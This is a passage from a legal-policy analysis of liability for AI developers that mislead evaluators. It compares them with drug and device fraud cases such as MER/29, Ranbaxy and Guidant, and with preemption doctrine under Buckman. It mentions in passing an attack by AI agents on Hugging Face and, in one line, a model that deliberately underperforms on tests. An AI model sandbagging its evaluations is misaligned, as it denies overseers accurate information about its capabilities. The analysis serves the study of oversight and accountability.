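Slabe wants a similar offence for harm caused by AI systems. He argues that no existing crime clearly covers the attack on Hugging Face, since the AI agents that carried it out are not legal persons. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it, including for internal use. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions.

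The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed treating an AI system's conduct as the conduct of the company that controls and benefits from it. Slabe objects that this would make the quality of the company's safeguards irrelevant to its guilt. Courts would also have to infer a state of mind from a pattern of harmful behaviour, which might be hard to prove. Slabe also rejects criminal liability without any defence, because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the meaning of a conviction and could discourage useful work.

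His offence would cover a developer that hid the 45% result only if its model later caused serious harm. The hidden result would then be strong evidence that the developer's precautions were unreasonable.

Legislators could instead make it a crime to mislead an evaluator. Britain has a precedent in the Online Safety Act 2023, under which a company commits an offence if it knowingly or recklessly gives the regulator Ofcom materially false information in response to a formal notice. A similar AI offence could close the main gaps in Section 1001 by covering half-truths and statements made to approved private evaluators.

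The case against a new offence of misleading evaluators is strongest while testing is voluntary, because a developer could avoid the offence by refusing to be tested. Compulsory testing would remove that option. The offence could also expose scientists to prosecution for honest disagreements about what a result means. Legislators could reduce this risk by limiting the offence to facts that a court can check against the test logs.

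## How drug and device regulators have dealt with deception

A prosecutor can punish a company for deceiving a regulator, and a regulator that approves products can also withdraw an approval the company obtained by deception. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell drugs and many medical devices, relying mainly on tests that the companies run themselves. If it learns that a company falsified those tests, it can cancel the approval, stop work on the company's other applications and, in many drug cases, ban the people responsible from the industry. It gained the last two powers only after a scandal over generic drugs in the late 1980s. Before then, a company could delay FDA action for a long time, as an earlier case shows.

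### The falsified tests of MER/29

Richardson-Merrell sold the drug MER/29 to lower cholesterol. *Toole v. Richardson-Merrell Inc*, a 1967 California Court of Appeal decision in a patient's suit, describes how the company misreported its animal tests. In 1959 a senior scientist told a technician to falsify a chart of monkeys' weights by extending some records past the dates the laboratory had killed the animals and adding a monkey that had never existed. When she protested, her supervisor told her to do as the scientist said "and be quiet".

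The company included the chart in the application it filed with the FDA that July. It also reported that four of the eight rats in one study had died, when all eight had, and made up weights and blood tests for dead rats. In February 1960 it finished a long-term study in which 25 of 36 rats developed clouding in their eyes. It withheld that result, and the FDA approved the drug in April.

Outsiders soon saw the same problem. Two months after the launch, a Florida researcher told the company and the FDA that her rats' eyes had clouded. When the FDA asked for comment, the company replied that it had seen eye changes in only one group of animals. In October 1961, after the Mayo Clinic reported cataracts in two patients, the FDA demanded all the company's data on harmful effects. The company still left out a study in which every female rat had developed clouded eyes and 20 of 24 males had gone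 blind.

FDA officials thought MER/29 should come off the market, but in November 1961 they settled for a strong warning letter to doctors. In April 1962 they arrived unannounced at the manufacturer's laboratories and took its records of animal experiments. The company then asked to withdraw the drug, and the FDA suspended its approval on 22 May. About 400,000 people had taken the drug, and doctors had reported 490 cases of cataracts.

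The Second Circuit (1967), hearing another patient's suit, thought the inspection had hastened the withdrawal by a few days at most, because reports of cataracts were already mounting. But the inspection exposed the invented monkey data, which nearly three years of correspondence had not. Prosecutors charged the company with twelve counts of withholding information from the FDA and making false statements to it. The company pleaded no contest to eight and paid $80,000, about 1% of the drug's first-year sales of $7 million. The U.S. Courts' survey of mass litigation, *Individual Characteristics of Mass Torts Congregations*, records suspended sentences in the case.

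Patients' suits cost the company far more than the criminal fine. Carden (1976), in *Punitive Damages in Products Liability Cases*, counts well over 1,000 claims. Allen Toole, who lost the lenses of both eyes, was awarded $425,000 after the judge reduced the jury's figure. That award was more than five times the fine and included $250,000 in punitive damages, which the California court upheld because the scientist who ordered the false chart was senior enough to bind the company. The Second Circuit threw out punitive damages in another case because it saw no proof that anyone above the scientist knew. Both courts required management involvement but disagreed about how senior the managers had to be.

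Richardson-Merrell also argued in the California case that it had to submit reports only of "adequate" tests, and an AI developer might argue the same. The court replied that a company could then call its favourable tests adequate and send only those. The statute required "full reports", and the FDA, not the applicant, had to judge each test's worth. Under a rule like that, the developer in the pathogen example could not leave out the unrestricted trial by calling it a poor test.

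### The generic-drug scandal

The maker of a generic drug, a copy of an existing drug, does not have to repeat the original clinical trials but must show that the copy delivers the same active ingredient to the body in the same way. In 1988 Mylan, a manufacturer that suspected FDA staff of favouring its rivals, gave a House subcommittee evidence from private detectives. The FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991) reports that by July 1991 investigators had found that four agency employees had taken illegal gratuities and that eleven companies had falsified data in their applications.

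One of the simplest frauds was to test the wrong product. Vitarine Pharmaceuticals was supposed to compare its copy of the blood-pressure drug Dyazide with the brand-name version, but it used the brand-name drug in place of the copy, so the results matched. An AI developer does much the same if it has evaluators test one model and then releases another.

Some companies paid modest fines. Pink Sheet's *Chelsea Labs Guilty Plea on Meclofenamate Sodium* reported that the company was fined $500,000 for shipping an arthritis drug that the FDA had approved in 1986 on a falsified application. Mutual Pharmaceutical paid $3.25 million, and a jury convicted two of its executives of offences that included lying to the FDA. But the FDA could not tell from a fine which of a guilty company's other drugs it could trust.

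### Suspending a company's applications

The agency's answer was its 1991 fraud policy, now known as the Application Integrity Policy. If a pattern of misconduct raises a significant question about a company's data, the FDA can stop the scientific review of its pending applications and first check whether the data are reliable. To restart the review, the company ordinarily has to do four things:

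- cooperate with investigators;
- remove everyone involved in the misconduct from work the FDA regulates;
- hire outside consultants to help look for other false data, and let the FDA see their reports at the same time as the company does;
- commit in writing to a plan for preventing a repeat, signed by the chief executive or another top official.

The FDA then inspects the company again.

The FDA's fraud policy covers more than the application in which the agency found the fraud. *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991), the notice that answered public comments, gives two reasons. Every company that had given FDA employees illegal gratuities had also submitted fraudulent data, and in most cases where the agency found fraud or discrepancies in one application, it found more in the company's other applications.

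The FDA can stop relying on a company's data without proving that anyone meant to deceive it. Companies asked the agency to require proof of intent, but it refused because careless work can make data just as unreliable. A similar policy would be useful for AI, where a low score may come from fraud, weak elicitation or a model that deliberately underperformed. A regulator could stop relying on a developer's results before it knew the cause.

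Some commenters objected that stopping all of a company's reviews amounted to banning it, which Congress had not authorised, and others wanted a hearing first. The FDA replied that a pause was not a penalty, because the agency could still approve the applications later. The length of some pauses makes that argument hard to accept. The FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* shows that Diagnostic Products Corporation spent 18 months under the policy and Hill Dermaceuticals ten years. Eleven companies were still on the list in 2026, five of which had gone out of business.

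The policy is also discretionary. The FDA can keep reviewing an important new treatment while it checks the data. It cannot force a company to take the corrective steps, so its leverage comes from the company's need for approval. Gibbs (2005), a lawyer who specialises in FDA matters, called the policy powerful but still relatively unknown and warned that the FDA was applying it to device makers as well as the drug companies that had caused the scandal.

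### Withdrawing approvals and banning people

The drug statute directs the FDA to withdraw an approval, after notice and the chance of a hearing, if the application contains an untrue statement of a material fact. The agency does not have to show that the drug is unsafe or that the company lied. When the data are fraudulent, the FDA ordinarily does not let the company keep its approval by submitting better data. The company must file a new application that identifies what was false in the old one, and its most senior official should certify it. The FDA can treat honest errors more leniently.

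In 1991 the FDA told commenters that it had no power to debar anyone, or ban them from the approval process. Congress granted that power in the Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992. If a company is convicted of a federal felony connected with the approval of a generic drug, the FDA must refuse its generic applications for one to ten years, and permanently for some repeat offences. An individual convicted of a felony connected with the approval or regulation of any drug is permanently banned from working in any role for a company with an approved or pending drug application. Someone who gives investigators substantial help can ask the FDA to end the ban early, which gives junior staff a reason to testify against their managers.

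| FDA power | What the agency needs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Application Integrity Policy | A pattern of misconduct or errors that casts doubt on the data | Reviews stop until the company shows its data are reliable |
| Withdrawal of approval | An untrue statement of a material fact in the application | The company can no longer sell the product |
| Debarment | Usually a criminal conviction | The company cannot file certain applications, or the person cannot work in the drug industry |

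According to the Department of Justice's brief in *Buckman Company v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee*, part of the bone-screw litigation, the FDA can also seek injunctions, fines and seizures, and any citizen who believes an applicant committed fraud can petition the agency to act. However, only the government can enforce the statute.

### Bard, Guidant and Ranbaxy

Later cases show that companies can still hide problems from the FDA for years, especially after a product has gone on sale.

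C.R. Bard sold balloon catheters for opening blocked heart arteries. In the late 1980s it concealed malfunctions from the FDA and sold versions that it had changed without approval. In October 1993 it agreed to plead guilty to 391 counts and pay $61 million. A jury later convicted three former executives of conspiring to defraud the agency, but in *United States v. Prigmore* (2001) an appeals court overturned the convictions because the trial judge had not properly explained to the jury an ambiguous rule about which design changes needed approval. Even if a company pleads guilty to end a case, its executives may still have good reason to dispute what the rule meant. If an AI developer's duty to report a changed model were equally unclear, its managers could use the same defence.

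Guidant made implanted defibrillators, which shock a failing heart back into rhythm. By 2002 it knew that one model could short-circuit and fail to deliver the shock. It corrected the design but kept selling older units, and in 2003 it told the FDA that the changes did not affect safety or effectiveness. In March 2005 a 21-year-old student with one of the older units died. His doctors urged Guidant to warn other physicians. When it declined, they took the story to *The New York Times*, and Guidant announced a recall within weeks of the article.

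Guidant pleaded guilty to two misdemeanours over its reports to the FDA. A federal judge rejected the first plea deal in 2010 because it did not include probation, then approved one that did. In January 2011, nearly six years after the student's death, the court imposed penalties of about $296 million. That was roughly 1% of the $27 billion or so that Boston Scientific had paid for Guidant in 2006.

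Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, gave the FDA false dates for stability tests, which show whether a drug keeps its strength in storage. A company has to test samples months apart, but Ranbaxy had run some of the tests on the same day or within a few days of each other. Dinesh Thakur, a manager who had examined the data, reported the company to the FDA in 2005. The agency blocked imports of more than 30 Ranbaxy drugs in 2008 and put the company's plant at Paonta Sahib under the Application Integrity Policy in February 2009.

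The criminal case took another four years. In May 2013 Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company paid $500 million to settle criminal and civil claims. Thakur received more than $48 million of that under the False Claims Act, which rewards people who expose fraud against the government. US prosecutors charged no executives. The Paonta Sahib plant was still on the FDA's list in 2026, 17 years after the agency added it and 13 years after the guilty plea.

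The FDA could inspect both Ranbaxy and Guidant, but an insider, Thakur, exposed Ranbaxy, and two doctors exposed Guidant. Like the European Commission, the FDA depended on someone telling it where to look. After Thakur did, the FDA restricted Ranbaxy's sales years before prosecutors obtained a conviction.

### Why Theranos's investors mattered more than its patients

Theranos claimed its machines could run many blood tests on a few drops from a finger, but it ran most of its tests on other companies' equipment, and some of its own results were unreliable. Former employees took their concerns to regulators and *The Wall Street Journal*. After an inspection in 2015, federal officials moved to revoke the certificate of the company's California laboratory and bar its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, from running a laboratory for two years.

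Prosecutors charged Holmes with defrauding both investors and patients. In January 2022 a jury convicted her on four counts, all of which concerned investors, and acquitted her on the four that concerned patients. She received a sentence of more than 11 years. The verdicts probably differed because Holmes had spoken to investors herself and sent them documents, while most patients knew the company only through advertisements and pharmacies. Patients can still be the victims in such a case, since another jury convicted the company's former president, Ramesh Balwani, on the patient counts as well.

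Patients got some money back under consumer law. In 2017, Theranos agreed to pay $4.65 million to refund Arizona customers after the state's attorney general took action.

An AI developer may be easier to prosecute for deceiving investors than for endangering the public. If the developer in the pathogen example had sent investors its reassuring result while hiding the 45% result, prosecutors could point to a specific document, the people who received it and the money they paid. But materiality would be harder to prove than it was for Theranos, because some investors, like some customers, might welcome a more capable model.

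### The certifier that PIP deceived

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. In Europe, private companies called notified bodies check whether manufacturers of such devices meet the legal standards. PIP's notified body, TÜV Rheinland of Germany, had certified PIP's quality system since the 1990s. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. French officials found the silicone in March 2010, when they inspected the factory after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. About 300,000 women worldwide had received the implants.

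A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison, but PIP had gone bankrupt and could not compensate the women. Many of them sued TÜV, which replied that PIP had deceived it too.

One German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had read PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to inspect without warning, test the devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. Under the ruling, national law determined when a certifier that failed in these duties had to pay patients. Schmitt lost in Germany, but in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held TÜV liable for negligence towards women with PIP implants.

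The deceived certifier was therefore both a victim and a defendant. An AI auditor could be in the same position if a developer showed it false logs and someone was harmed after relying on its report. The auditor would be at less legal risk if it had followed up every inconsistency. A contract that lets the developer choose which records the auditor sees may excuse the auditor for missing some inconsistencies, but it would not excuse ignoring a warning. EU rules have since required notified bodies to make unannounced visits to device makers, which few AI evaluators have the right to do.

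### How far the comparison holds for AI

A drug maker cannot sell a new product until the FDA approves it, so the agency can cost the company money by pausing its review, without going to court. US developers do not need federal approval to release a frontier model. If METR or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation stopped reviewing a developer's models because it no longer trusted the data, the developer could still release them. The European Commission can restrict or recall a model, but developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing one.

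The second difference is that FDA officials could enter Richardson-Merrell's laboratories and compare its charts with its animal records, whereas most AI evaluators, including METR at Anthropic, have only the access the developer has agreed to give. A state attorney general can subpoena test logs, but usually does so after something has gone wrong.

Even where a government can demand the logs, it may have trouble interpreting them. Ranbaxy had to test its samples at fixed intervals under fixed conditions, so an inspector could see from the dates that it had not done so. AI testing has few protocols that set even the number of attempts a model should get. An inspector who found the unrestricted trial could therefore prove that the developer had hidden it, but the developer could still argue in its defence that the science is unsettled.

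That difficulty weakens the comparison less than it seems to, because most of the companies in these cases reported on nonexistent test animals, switched products, changed dates or withheld results, rather than choosing a debatable method. AI developers can do similar things, and test logs would expose this. Applying the duty that the California court enforced against Richardson-Merrell would also avoid arguments about method. A law could require developers to report every dangerous-capability test they ran, including those they considered flawed, and leave regulators to decide how much weight each deserved.

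The Application Integrity Policy would also suit an industry that replaces its products quickly. A penalty can come too late to affect the model it concerns, but distrust of the company's data would carry over to its next model. If no regulator could withhold approval, though, the effect on the developer would depend on whether customers, insurers or governments refused to use a model that no trusted evaluator had reviewed.

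## Why courts bar private suits over deceiving a federal regulator

The FDA has no power to compensate people injured by a product it was deceived into approving. Patients have therefore sued companies for fraud on the agency, which means deceiving a regulator to obtain its clearance. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that federal law preempts such suits when the regulator is the FDA. A person harmed by an AI model might want to bring the same kind of suit against a developer that hid a dangerous test result from the government. Most of the Court's reasons do not apply to current AI testing, but they would apply if Congress created an agency to license models.

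### The bone screws

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) concerned plates and screws that surgeons fixed to patients' spines. Their manufacturer, AcroMed, wanted to avoid the FDA's full review of high-risk devices, which took the agency an average of 1,200 hours per application. A quicker route, known as 510(k), was open to any device substantially equivalent to one sold before 1976. AcroMed applied in 1984, and again in September 1985, to sell its device for spinal surgery. The FDA refused both times, the second time saying that the device posed potential risks that other spinal devices did not.

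In December 1985 AcroMed and its consultant, Buckman, tried again, this time filing separate applications for the device's plates and screws. They said that both were for the long bones of the arms and legs. The FDA cleared them two months later. Doctors may legally use a device for a purpose the FDA has not cleared, which is called off-label use, and surgeons then put the parts in patients' spines.

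About 2,300 lawsuits followed. The Department of Justice, which supported Buckman, said the claim against the consultant did not depend on any defect in the screws. The patients alleged that AcroMed had intended the screws only for the spine, that the FDA would have refused clearance if it had known this, and that without clearance the screws would never have reached them. Their claim differed from an ordinary fraud claim, in which the person suing has relied on the lie, because they were suing over the consequences of the FDA's reliance on it.

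It was even debatable whether the statement was false. Buckman said that a device's "intended use" meant the use for which the company was seeking clearance, while the appeals court thought it meant the use for which the company planned to market the device. A court therefore had to interpret the FDA's disclosure rule before it could find the statement false.

### Why federal law displaced the claim

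All nine justices agreed that the suit could not go ahead, and seven joined the Court's opinion. The seven relied on implied preemption rather than on any clause in which Congress had banned such suits. Implied preemption requires only that the claim conflict with the federal scheme.

Courts normally presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law on health and safety. The Supreme Court refused to apply that presumption in *Buckman* because states have not traditionally policed lies to federal agencies. A federal statute had prompted AcroMed's application to the FDA and dictated what it must cover, so the Court considered the company's relationship with the agency federal from beginning to end.

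The Court then pointed to the FDA's own powers against fraud and to the federal government's exclusive right to enforce the statute. The agency needs discretion in using these powers because it has to balance keeping unsafe devices off the market, letting useful ones on quickly, and not telling doctors how to practise medicine. Juries applying the laws of fifty states could upset that balance by imposing large damages for something the FDA considered minor. A company might then decide not to seek clearance for a device with valuable off-label uses.

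The last reason was that companies fearing a jury might later find their disclosures inadequate would have an incentive to send the FDA "a deluge of information" that it did not want, which would slow its reviews. The Department of Justice added that patients' lawyers would want to question officials about what they had known and what they would have decided if they had known more.

The Court did not bar ordinary injury claims. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), it had let a patient sue over an allegedly defective pacemaker part because a manufacturer's duty to take reasonable care does not come from the FDA's rules, unlike a duty to tell the FDA about a device's intended use. After *Buckman*, a claimant therefore has to ask whether the claim would still make sense if the agency had never existed.

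### Justice Stevens's narrower view

Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, agreed that the patients should lose but would not have barred every suit of this kind. The patients had to prove that the FDA would have kept the screws off the market if it had known the truth. By the time of the case, the FDA knew about the allegations and had done nothing to take the screws off the market, so Stevens thought the patients could not prove this.

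Stevens would have decided differently if the FDA had found fraud and taken the screws off the market. A jury would not have to guess what the agency would have done, and its officials would have little to testify about. Damages would support the FDA's decision by giving companies another reason to tell the truth. Stevens noted that the federal government had taken a similar position in 1994, in a suit against the catheter maker C.R. Bard, but later abandoned it. He objected that the majority's reasoning left victims with no remedy even when a suit could not harm the agency.

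### When a drug maker's immunity depends on honesty

The next dispute concerned state laws that protect companies. In 1995 Michigan made drug makers immune from product-liability suits over FDA-approved drugs if the drug and its label complied with the approval. A company lost this immunity if it had intentionally withheld or misrepresented information it had to give the FDA, and the FDA would otherwise have refused or withdrawn approval. Two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether patients could still use that exception after *Buckman*.

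Julia Garcia took the painkiller Duract in 1997, suffered liver failure and needed a transplant. Michigan law gave the drug's manufacturer immunity unless it had deceived the FDA. In *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst Laboratories* (2004), the Sixth Circuit held that a state court could not decide for itself whether the manufacturer had done so. The exception would apply only if the federal government had already found fraud, which it had not done in Garcia's case. She argued that the whole immunity law should then be struck down, but the court thought Michigan's legislators would have preferred immunity with a narrower exception to no immunity, so the manufacturer kept its protection.

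In *Desiano v. Warner-Lambert* (2006), the Second Circuit reached the opposite result for Michigan patients who said the diabetes drug Rezulin had injured them. It gave three reasons for distinguishing *Buckman*. First, Michigan was setting its own injury law, so the presumption against preemption applied. Second, the patients were suing over duties that manufacturers had long owed to consumers, and proof that the company had deceived the FDA would not be enough to win. Third, the patients did not have to raise the deception, because it became relevant only if the company used FDA approval as a defence.

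The court also doubted that its ruling would lead companies to send the FDA too many documents. In most states, juries in ordinary drug cases can already hear evidence about what a company told the agency, so companies have a reason to disclose too much anyway. The court thought this incentive would increase appreciably only if deceiving the FDA were the sole basis for liability.

The U.S. Department of Justice's brief in *Warner-Lambert Co., LLC v. Kent*, filed when the Rezulin case reached the Supreme Court, argued that these differences did not matter, because a jury would still have to decide whether the FDA had been misled and what it would otherwise have done, whether fraud was part of the patients' claim or an answer to the company's defence. The patients, represented by Public Citizen, replied that Michigan was only refusing to treat an approval as proof of safety when the company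 had obtained it with bad information, and was not punishing anyone for lying to the FDA.

The Rezulin evidence shows that requiring an official finding can block a suit even when patients have other evidence of deception. According to Public Citizen, a Warner-Lambert executive told an FDA committee in 1996 that liver injuries among patients taking the drug were "comparable to placebo", when the rate was more than three times the placebo rate. The patients also cited an email in which an FDA medical officer said the agency would not have approved one use of the drug if it had known the true data. No court had tested these allegations, but even if they were true, the patients would have lost in the Sixth Circuit because one officer's email is not a finding by the agency. The FDA later withdrew its approval of Rezulin without ever determining that the company had deceived it.

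The Supreme Court could not settle the disagreement in *Warner-Lambert Co. v. Kent* (2008) because Chief Justice John Roberts took no part and the other justices split four to four. The tie left the lower court's judgment in place, so the Rezulin patients could continue their suits. But it set no precedent for other courts, as McGuireWoods' *Supreme Court Deadlock on Whether Michigan “Fraud-on-the-FDA” Exception is Pre-empted Under Buckman* (2008) pointed out.

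The Fifth Circuit later sided with the Sixth. Texas law presumes that a drug's warnings were adequate if the FDA approved them, unless the company withheld or misrepresented required information. Caffrey and da Costa (2012), in *The Circuit Court Split On 'Fraud On The FDA' Continues*, report that the Fifth Circuit let patients use this exception only when the FDA had found fraud. The Sixth Circuit has also stopped patients from avoiding the rule by leaving the word "fraud" out of their claims. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Widening a Circuit Split, the Sixth Circuit Expands Preemption for Fraud-on-the-FDA Claims* reports that, in a case about the psoriasis drug Raptiva, the court treated a failure to file required reports as "arguably a species of fraud on the agency".

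Michigan has since repealed the immunity that caused the dispute. The Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate S.B. 410* (2024) explains that the repeal took effect on 13 February 2024 but does not revive claims for earlier injuries. The immunity had blocked suits by the state as well as by patients. In 2011 Michigan's attorney general tried to recover public money spent on the painkiller Vioxx, alleging that its maker had misrepresented the drug's safety, but a state appeals court stopped the suit because the FDA had approved the drug.

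### Ordinary claims after Riegel and Levine

Two other Supreme Court cases show that a patient's remaining rights depend heavily on how Congress wrote the statute. The law on medical devices expressly bars states from imposing safety requirements that differ from or add to federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held 8–1 that this clause blocks many claims over devices that have passed the FDA's full review, including claims of negligent design and testing (the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*). Patients may still bring "parallel" claims, in which state law requires only what federal law already requires. The Court did not decide whether the plaintiffs had such a claim because they raised the argument too late, according to SCOTUSblog's *More On The Decision in Riegel v. Medtronic*.

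Under *Riegel* and *Buckman*, these patients can sue only over conduct that violated federal law and also breached a duty that state law independently imposes. *Riegel* bars the claim if the company broke no federal rule, and *Buckman* bars it if the patient is suing merely because the company broke one.

Congress has never written a similar clause for prescription drugs, and in *Wyeth v Levine* (2009) the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a jury verdict for a patient injured by one. Diana Levine lost part of an arm to gangrene after an injection of the anti-nausea drug Phenergan, and a Vermont jury found that the drug's label had not warned strongly enough about one method of injecting it. The manufacturer argued that the FDA had approved the label, but the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission, and there was evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations.

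*Levine* also limits an agency's ability to preempt state law by declaration alone. In 2006, the FDA declared that its approval of a label preempted conflicting state law. The Court gave that declaration no weight because the FDA had not let the states comment on it and had reversed its long-standing position without a reasoned explanation. In a separate opinion, Justice Stephen Breyer noted that a formal regulation might have a stronger effect.

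Lower courts still apply *Buckman* firmly. In September 2025 a federal court in California dismissed *Gibson v. Advanced Bionics*, in which buyers of a cochlear implant alleged that its maker had given the FDA fraudulent test results. Yeary (2025), writing for a blog that generally sides with manufacturers, reports that the court found the fraud claims expressly and impliedly preempted, and noted that the FDA knew about the allegations and had taken no action.

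In *Monsanto v. Durnell* (June 2026), its latest major ruling on the subject, the Supreme Court held 7–2 that federal pesticide law bars claims that the weedkiller Roundup should have carried a cancer warning, when the Environmental Protection Agency had approved the label without one. The ruling rests on an express preemption clause in the pesticide statute. The law firm Wiley's *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA’s Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026) reads the decision as applying that statute's wording. On that reading, the decision does little to help an AI developer, because no federal AI statute contains such a clause.

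### What if the agency never acts?

Critics of *Buckman* object that it makes victims depend on an agency that may lack the staff or the will to investigate. In *Levine*, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that manufacturers knew more about their products than it did. Lawsuits can uncover dangers that the agency has missed. But in the Fifth and Sixth Circuits, a patient with good evidence of deception must wait until the FDA also discovers the deception. The patient can petition the agency, but that does not guarantee an investigation.

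An agency may also have reasons to avoid a finding of fraud. According to the Michigan Legislature, supporters of the state's repeal argued that officials hesitate to pursue companies for deception because a conviction could bar those companies from selling to public health programmes. In the Rezulin case, the FDA could protect future patients by getting the drug off the market. Proving that the company had lied would have taken more work without protecting patients any further from that drug.

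The government replies that private suits would make a shortage of staff worse. If thousands of patients each asked what the FDA would have done with accurate data, its scientists would spend time on old applications instead of new ones. An agency that stays silent may also have looked at the allegation and concluded that the missing data would have changed nothing, in which case a jury that punished the company would be overruling the agency. Patients can still sue over a defective product or an inadequate warning where no other rule prevents it, as a lawyer for the industry told the Supreme Court during the argument in *Buckman*.

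The concern about officials' time is a good reason to limit these suits, but it does not justify barring them after the agency has found fraud. At that point, Stevens's approach would take little of the FDA's time. His approach would not help people whose complaints the agency never investigates, though, and the argument that the agency's silence is a decision is weak unless the agency has examined the evidence. The worry about paperwork is hard to assess. Public Citizen argued that courts had considered companies' disclosures to regulators for decades without any sign that this had obstructed the regulators' work.

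### Why the bar hardly applies to AI today

Suppose the developer in the pathogen example gives CAISI, the federal testing centre, only its reassuring trial and hides the 45% result. Someone then uses the model in an attack, and a victim sues the developer for deceiving CAISI. The developer would cite *Buckman*, but most of what the Court relied on in that case would be absent from this one.

| What the Court relied on in *Buckman* | FDA and medical devices | CAISI today | A federal agency that licensed models |
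|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law makes the company apply and sets what it must disclose | Yes | No, testing is voluntary | Yes |
| The agency has its own powers to punish deception | Yes | No, it would have to involve prosecutors | Probably |
| The suit challenges a decision to let the product on the market | Yes | No, CAISI makes no such decision | Yes |
| Fear of suits could swamp the agency with information | Yes | Possibly, though developers might refuse testing instead | Yes |
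| Only the federal government can enforce the statute | Yes | No comparable statute | Depends on what Congress wrote |

The developer can reasonably argue that lying to CAISI is still lying to a federal body, which states have not traditionally policed. *Buckman* cited *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), in which the Court let judge-made federal law displace state law to protect "uniquely federal" interests. The developer could therefore argue that federal law displaces the state claim even without a licensing statute. But it would still have to show a serious conflict with federal policy, and making false statements to the federal government is already a crime, which suggests that federal policy is to punish such lies.

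The other argument for barring suits is that developers will stop volunteering for tests if they can be sued for damages over their answers. This is a more realistic danger for CAISI than for the FDA, because a drug company cannot sell a new drug without dealing with the FDA. Congress might decide to protect honest mistakes for this reason, but it is a weaker reason for a court to protect deliberate lies when Congress has not created a regulatory scheme that the suit could disrupt.

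A victim who overcame the preemption defence would probably still lose on causation, a reason closer to Stevens's. The bone-screw patients could at least argue that AcroMed needed the FDA's clearance. CAISI cannot block a release, so the victim would have to prove that an honest answer would have stopped the attack in some other way. That might be possible if the developer had promised to delay the release whenever CAISI found a serious danger, but otherwise the causal link is speculative.

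The victim would do better to allege that the developer released a dangerous model without reasonable care. That claim does not depend on any federal disclosure rule, and the hidden trial could help show that the developer knew of the danger. *Buckman* is even less likely to bar a suit over a lie to METR or to a customer, provided that METR was not collecting the information for a federal agency.

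### Deceiving a state regulator

*Buckman*'s reasoning about an inherently federal relationship would not apply to a false report to California's Office of Emergency Services, because a state law, SB 53, creates the duty to report and California decides how to enforce it. A court would instead have to decide whether California's legislators meant to allow any private suits. They let only the attorney general seek SB 53's penalties, which suggests that a private person cannot sue simply because the developer broke the Act, but does not show that they meant to abolish older claims such as negligence.

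The private claimant would also face the same difficulty proving causation, since California does not approve models either. The attorney general would not have to prove it, because SB 53 penalises a misleading statement whether or not it caused harm.

If the developer sent the same false report to California and CAISI, it could argue that federal law bars a state penalty for lying to CAISI. The Department of Justice made a similar argument in *Buckman*, saying that a state could not set up its own body to punish fraud on the FDA. California's attorney general can avoid the developer's argument by suing over the copy sent to California or over the public version.

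The argument for barring suits would be harder to avoid if a state used its power to accept federal incident reports in place of reports to the state. The developer's only false report might then be one that federal law required and a federal agency received. A state that allows this should require developers to send it an identical copy, so that it can still penalise them for lying directly to its officials.

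States should be equally careful about rewarding developers for passing federal tests. A law that protected a developer from lawsuits after a favourable CAISI evaluation, unless it had deceived CAISI, would closely resemble Michigan's. In the Fifth and Sixth Circuits, a developer that had lied might keep its protection until a federal agency found that it had deceived CAISI. Legislators could reduce that risk by making protection depend on what the developer disclosed to the state.

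### How a new federal regulator could restore the bar

Congress has been considering bills that would create a federal AI regulator. If one of these bills required developers to submit their test results before release and gave the agency its own penalties for deception, a developer could make nearly the same argument as Buckman. A victim could no longer sue on the claim that an honest report would have led the agency to block the model, even though causation would be much easier to prove.

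The statute's wording would determine which other claims victims lost. If Congress followed the drug statute and included no preemption clause, many claims about inadequate warnings or careless design would probably survive under *Levine*. If Congress copied the preemption clause for medical devices or pesticides, victims would lose many of those claims too. The agency could not displace state law merely by announcing that its approval did so, although a regulation with the force of law might.

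A general clause preserving state law might not save fraud-on-the-agency claims. In *Buckman*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated its earlier holding that such a clause does not prevent courts from finding an implied conflict between state and federal law. To allow these suits, Congress would have to state specifically that people harmed by a model can sue its developer for deceiving the agency, or give them a federal private right of action.

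The statute could also adopt Stevens's compromise and allow the suit once the agency had found deception. To keep the agency from blocking a claim by doing nothing, the statute could let an injured person request a finding and give the agency a deadline to answer. The agency would have the first chance to decide whether the developer had deceived it, but if it missed the deadline, a court could decide from the developer's test logs and the agency's written file, without calling officials to testify.

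## Private suits that remain open

*Buckman* bars only claims that depend on deceiving a federal agency. Investors, injured people, customers, competitors and advocacy groups can still sue a developer over their own losses, and insiders can sue for money the government lost. A misleading test result is rarely enough, and many claims fail because the plaintiff can't connect it to a loss that the particular law recognises.

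### Investors

Rule 10b-5 protects people who bought or sold shares, including shares in a private company. Their suits usually fail early, when a judge decides whether the complaint alleges enough for the case to proceed. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) studied nine such rulings in AI-related class actions filed between January 2023 and June 2025. In all nine, the judge dismissed at least part of the case, and the firm concluded that these suits were no more likely to survive than other securities class actions. Nine is a small sample, and a partial dismissal can leave the most valuable claim in place. Investors continue to file these suits, and Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 AI-related class actions in 2025, up 7% from 2024.

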